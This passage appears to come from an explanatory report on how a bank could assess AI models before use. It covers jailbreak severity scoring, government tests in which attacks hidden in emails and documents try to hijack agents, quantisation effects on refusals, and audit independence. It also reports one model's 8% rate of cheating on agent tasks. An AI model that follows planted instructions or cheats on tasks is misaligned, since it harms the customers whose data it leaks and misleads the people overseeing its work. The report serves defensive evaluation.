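The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the assessor stops there and the level is 0.

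Adding the scores creates the same problem as averaging properties. A jailbreak could produce very harmful output and still get a low total because it's narrow and hard to find. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level, for example if the jailbreak exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software, but never lower it.

The level also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak is at level 0.

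The bank could use a severity level to decide how quickly to respond to a newly reported jailbreak. It shouldn't choose between candidates by adding up their reported jailbreaks, because a model with five serious findings may be weaker than one with none, or more people may have tested it. Anthropic's draft covers only misuse for cyberattacks, so the bank can't use it to rate an email that tricks its assistant into sending out account data.

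### The case for a single rating

The bank has to combine the measurements somehow to make a decision. If it doesn't use a formula, a committee will weigh them informally, and may weigh them differently for a supplier it already likes. A written formula applies the same weights to every supplier, and anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and see how the ratings change.

A single number also helps buyers who don't have specialists. A small company is unlikely to read 17 benchmark results for each of ten models, but it might look up a ranking. If enough buyers do this, suppliers have a reason to improve whatever goes into the score, but also to neglect whatever it leaves out.

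Averaging also has a statistical advantage over taking the lowest score. Suppose each of model B's four scores has a standard error of 0.04, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the average is only 0.02. The lowest measured score, however, tends to be one that random error has pushed down. If B's true score is 0.78 on all four properties, its lowest measured score will be about 0.74 on average. A rule based on the lowest score therefore penalises models for noise, and the penalty grows as the bank measures more properties.

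### The case for minimum thresholds and separate profiles

In an average, a good result on one property can offset a bad result on another, even when that makes no sense to the buyer. Sorting emails equally well in every language doesn't make up for sending customers' balances to strangers. For failures like this, the bank needs a minimum threshold that a model has to meet whatever its other scores. With a threshold of 0.7 for each property, model A fails on privacy and model B passes, whatever the weights.

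*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a shared minimum for security, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that AI developers already run in production. Suppliers would therefore find it hard to argue that the standard is unrealistic, but current practice may not be good enough for every use.

Choosing the 0.7 threshold also takes judgement, since a model at 0.69 is hardly worse than one at 0.71. If the threshold were 0.75, model B's true score of 0.78 on every property would clear it, but with a standard error of 0.04 on each measured score, B would pass all four tests only about 36% of the time. The bank should test more when a result is close to the threshold, and rely on the threshold only when the margin of error is small enough.

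The bank can't use thresholds to choose between two models that both pass, so it also needs a profile with a separate result for each property. Gray Swan's tracker reports this way, and its page on Gemini 4 Neon lists eight results. One is an 8.0% rate of cheating on ordinary agent tasks, which a buyer couldn't have guessed from the model's results on chemical and biological misuse.

A tester can also publish a grade for each area alongside the overall grade, so that readers who care mainly about one area can use that grade instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* does this for AI companies rather than models. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic a C+ overall, an A− for information sharing and a D for existential safety.

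The bank could combine the two approaches by setting its thresholds before seeing any results, dropping the models that clearly fail, and comparing the profiles of the rest. If it still wants a weighted average, it should work out how much the weights would have to change to produce a different winner. Suppose model A's supplier fixed some leaks and raised its privacy score from 0.5 to 0.72. Both models would then pass a threshold of 0.7, and A would have the higher average unless privacy got more than two thirds of the weight. If the bank is sure it would give privacy less than that, it could pick A without settling on an exact weight.

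## Complete assessments before integration

Suppose the bank's open-weight candidate is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The bank can start from CAISI's July 2026 assessment, which covers the model's capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. CAISI didn't measure privacy or fairness, so the bank would have to run those tests itself.

### Hijacking and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2

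For the hijacking test, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It hid an attack in one of these and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, fully or in part. CAISI tried four attacker tasks through each of the three routes, for 12 combinations. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

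CAISI collected 31 attacks from public sources. For each model and combination, it found the attack that worked best on practice scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on separate ones. The separate scenarios matter because the best of 31 results is partly luck. If every attack really worked 10% of the time and testers tried each on 20 scenarios, the most successful would appear to work about 26% of the time.

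None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. That is a good sign for the bank, but even if the 12 combinations were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of combinations that would hijack the model would be about 22%.

CAISI also used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. The software tried one candidate attack at a time, and the testers tracked the success rate of the best one so far over five runs. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. This test covered only one attacker task and one attack route, so CAISI is right to call GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models. The bank should still give this result more weight than the zero, because it has to expect attackers who adapt.

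The safeguard results, which matter mainly for a public chatbot, were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyberattack requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the exploit-building tasks, which didn't state a malicious purpose. It was more cautious on sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but less cautious than the US models.

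Z.ai published no results on hijacking or safeguards, but it claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private programming benchmark, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly behind even the older Opus 4.6. The gap to Opus 4.8 was smaller on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The bank therefore has good reason to check a supplier's figures against private tests.

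The US models are harder to judge because CAISI measured their capabilities with the suppliers' filters off and the models' security with the filters on. Each setting suits its purpose, but filters that stop attacks can also block legitimate work, so a customer may not get the measured capability and the measured security at the same time.

### Hosting and quantisation

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used the FP8 version, which is quantised (its weights are rounded from 16 bits to 8 to save memory), because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. To check that quantisation hadn't made the model much worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. It didn't repeat the hijacking or safeguard tests on the 16-bit version.

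Capability benchmarks can miss a change in what a model refuses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so the change wasn't simply an improvement.

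Qwen2.5-3B got worse in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. The full model went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2%. The increase appeared larger when people labelled the replies, at about 19 points, but with a wide margin of error. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general ability predicted these changes. 4-bit copies of Llama and Qwen made with different software, llama.cpp, showed no such shift. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama, the model's predictions of ordinary text barely changed, but it complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often.

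*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a similar mismatch in another small model, Qwen3-4B. After 4-bit quantisation, the model complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%, while its score for following instructions barely changed (83.3% to 82.3%). Its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but with 300 prompts that increase could be due to chance. With a different quantisation method, compliance with unsafe requests fell to 11.0%.

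These models are far smaller than GLM-5.2, so the bank can't assume changes of the same size. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed no clear change in the rate of harmful replies, which is mildly reassuring about the FP8 version. But if the bank chooses a 4-bit copy to save on hardware, CAISI's results may not hold for it. The bank should run the same prompts through both versions and compare the overall rates rather than individual answers, because even the 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions.

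The bank could also pay a hosting company to run GLM-5.2, but CAISI's warning about Z.ai's own API applies to other hosts too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) explains that a host may have quantised or fine-tuned a model, or added safety layers, while keeping the same model name. *API-TAIL* (2026) says that hosts also choose the default instructions and randomness settings, usually without documenting them. Some of these choices could make the model safer.

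A dishonest host could answer some requests with a cheaper model. If 1% of attacks succeed against the real model and 20% against the substitute, using the substitute for one request in 20 would roughly double the overall success rate, to about 2%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that such a host might recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently. The bank can make this harder by sending test emails that look like its normal traffic.

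### What interviews can find

The bank can't learn from test scores whether anyone needs the assistant or who will look after it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assessment that covers how an organisation built a system as well as how the system performs. An outside assessor identifies the leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and people affected by the system. The assessor interviews them about each stage, from the original purpose to monitoring, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the process and the outcome at each stage on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

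The overall verdict also has four options. One is that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge, which keeps missing evidence separate from bad results.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. Leaders had pushed for the project to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team hadn't properly consulted its intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool.

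The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed was an end user who wanted to know what effect the model would have but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and the turnover had left gaps in what people knew about earlier decisions. No benchmark would have revealed these problems. Before it tests any model, the bank could look for similar problems with little effort by talking to the staff who answer emails.

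Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also assessed the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and usable. Three said it would need changes for companies that, like the bank, use other people's models. One such change would be a separate role for whoever integrates the model. One expert thought the framework less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment.

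The pilots are weak evidence that the method works. Kim and colleagues didn't collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so they barely tested the part that grades outcomes. They also used the first pilot to help design the grading scale and interviewed nobody affected by the housing tool. They acknowledge these limits and call the evidence exploratory. A study would need to follow assessed systems over time to find out whether they improve.

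### Testing the parts together

A bank that has tested its model, filter and document search separately still hasn't tested the assistant as a whole. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how effects can build up as each component passes its output to the next. In its example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report, even though each component may have worked as intended.

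Separate tests also can't show whether two defences fail on the same attacks. Suppose the bank's filter misses 10% of planted instructions, and the model, tested alone, follows 10% of them. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the model follows exactly the instructions the filter misses, 10% do.

A test of the finished assistant gives the right figure but often doesn't show the reason for it. Neumann and Singh point out that someone who sees only the final behaviour may not know which component caused a failure, or who should fix it. The bank can log what each component receives and passes on, then repeat the failed cases with one component changed at a time. This is harder if the agent chooses its own tools, because two runs on the same email may use different tools.

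Neumann and Singh argue conceptually and report no measurements, so it is unclear how often such failures happen. But the mechanism can be very simple, as with the two loan checks that became unfair only when combined.

### Why results expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because suppliers change their models, the surrounding software changes, and people start using the system differently. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. It suggests periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance; automated monitoring for things that change fast, such as an API's behaviour; and extra reviews after major events.

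A security score can also go out of date if someone publishes a better attack, even if the system hasn't changed. Keeping a fixed copy of an open-weight model protects the bank from unannounced updates but not from better attacks.

For the API candidate, the bank could send the same 100 hijacking emails every week. Suppose one in 100 attacks normally succeeds, and the bank investigates whenever four or more succeed in a week. If the true rate rose to 5%, each weekly test would have a 74% chance of triggering an investigation. If nothing changed, the bank would get about one false alarm a year. These figures are a rough guide because they assume that the emails succeed or fail independently. The bank should also replace some of the emails from time to time, because the supplier receives a copy of each one.

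### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

If the bank used a model to screen loan applicants in the EU, the law would eventually require some of this work. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

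Article 15 sets no minimum scores, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of those standards has been published so far, and it concerns quality management. For now, the bank would have to justify its own choice of tests and thresholds.

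The requirements don't apply yet either. A July 2026 amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which the National Law Review says includes credit assessment. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. An assistant that only sorts emails and drafts replies probably isn't high-risk. But Article 15 covers whole systems, so if the bank reused the model for loans, the supplier's test scores for the model wouldn't be enough.

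### Who did the testing

The bank should find out who paid for each result, who chose the tests and who could have stopped publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also recommends new ways to pay auditors, because an auditor who relies on a company for fees has a reason to please that company.

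A financially independent evaluator can still have too little access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares this with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised earlier. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

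*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to distinguish such arrangements. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A bank that reads "independently audited" in a supplier's brochure should therefore assume that the auditor accepted quite a lot without verifying it.

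Evaluators can also have an interest in the results. CAISI belongs to the US government, which has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. However, a bias against Chinese models wouldn't explain its finding that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, partly funded Kim and colleagues, which is another reason to want trials by other teams.

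### An order of assessment for the bank

The bank can put its checks roughly in order of cost, with the cheapest first, and fix the stop conditions in advance.

| Step | What the bank does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Asks the email staff what they need, names someone responsible, and lists forbidden actions and disclosures | Nobody wants the assistant or will take responsibility for it |
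| 2. Terms | Reads the contract and any test reports | The supplier can train on customers' emails, or change the model without notice |
| 3. Files | Checks downloaded weights for tampering, harmful code and backdoors | A signature fails, or nobody can explain an alarm |
| 4. Screening | Runs a few hundred emails and known hijacking attacks on the exact version it would use | The candidate clearly misses a minimum score |
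| 5. Privacy and fairness | Tests requests about invented customers, and compares errors between language groups | Private data reaches the wrong person, or the gap in errors is clearly above the limit |
| 6. Whole assistant | Connects the filters, tools and realistic data, and has experts attack the result | An attacker extracts account data or triggers a forbidden action |
| 7. Trial | Has staff approve every reply for a month | Staff catch a serious failure that the tests missed |

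The bank skips step 3 for the API candidate, so it has to rely more on step 2. If the bank runs the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, CAISI's results can replace some of the hijacking tests in step 4. They can't replace step 6, because the bank's tools and data differ from those in the simulated workplace.

Stopping doesn't always mean rejecting the candidate. If an attack succeeds because the assistant can email any address, the bank can restrict the addresses and repeat step 6. If neither candidate passes even then, the bank can give the assistant less to do, such as sorting emails without being able to look up accounts, so that it has much less to leak.

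Each extra step, like each separate minimum threshold, makes the bank more likely to reject a good model by chance, so it should retest borderline results before it stops the assessment.

After launch, certain events should trigger new tests:

| Event | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version, or the weekly test raises an alarm | Steps 4 to 6, and step 3 for new weights |
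| The bank changes the host or the quantisation | Steps 4 to 6, with the same prompts on the old and new versions, and step 3 for new files |
| The assistant gets a new tool, data source or permission | The privacy tests in step 5, and step 6 |
| The bank changes the instructions or a filter | Steps 4 to 6 |
| Someone publishes an attack on a similar system | That attack and some variations on it |
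| The bank starts serving customers in another language | Steps 4 and 5 in that language |
| The bank wants to use the model for loans | Everything, starting with the purpose |
| A year passes without any of these | Step 6, with new testers |

For each test, the bank should record the details that make scores comparable, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates. Otherwise it won't know whether a worse result next year comes from the model or from the test. The bank also needs a way to route emails back to staff while it retests, especially with the API candidate, whose old version may no longer be available.
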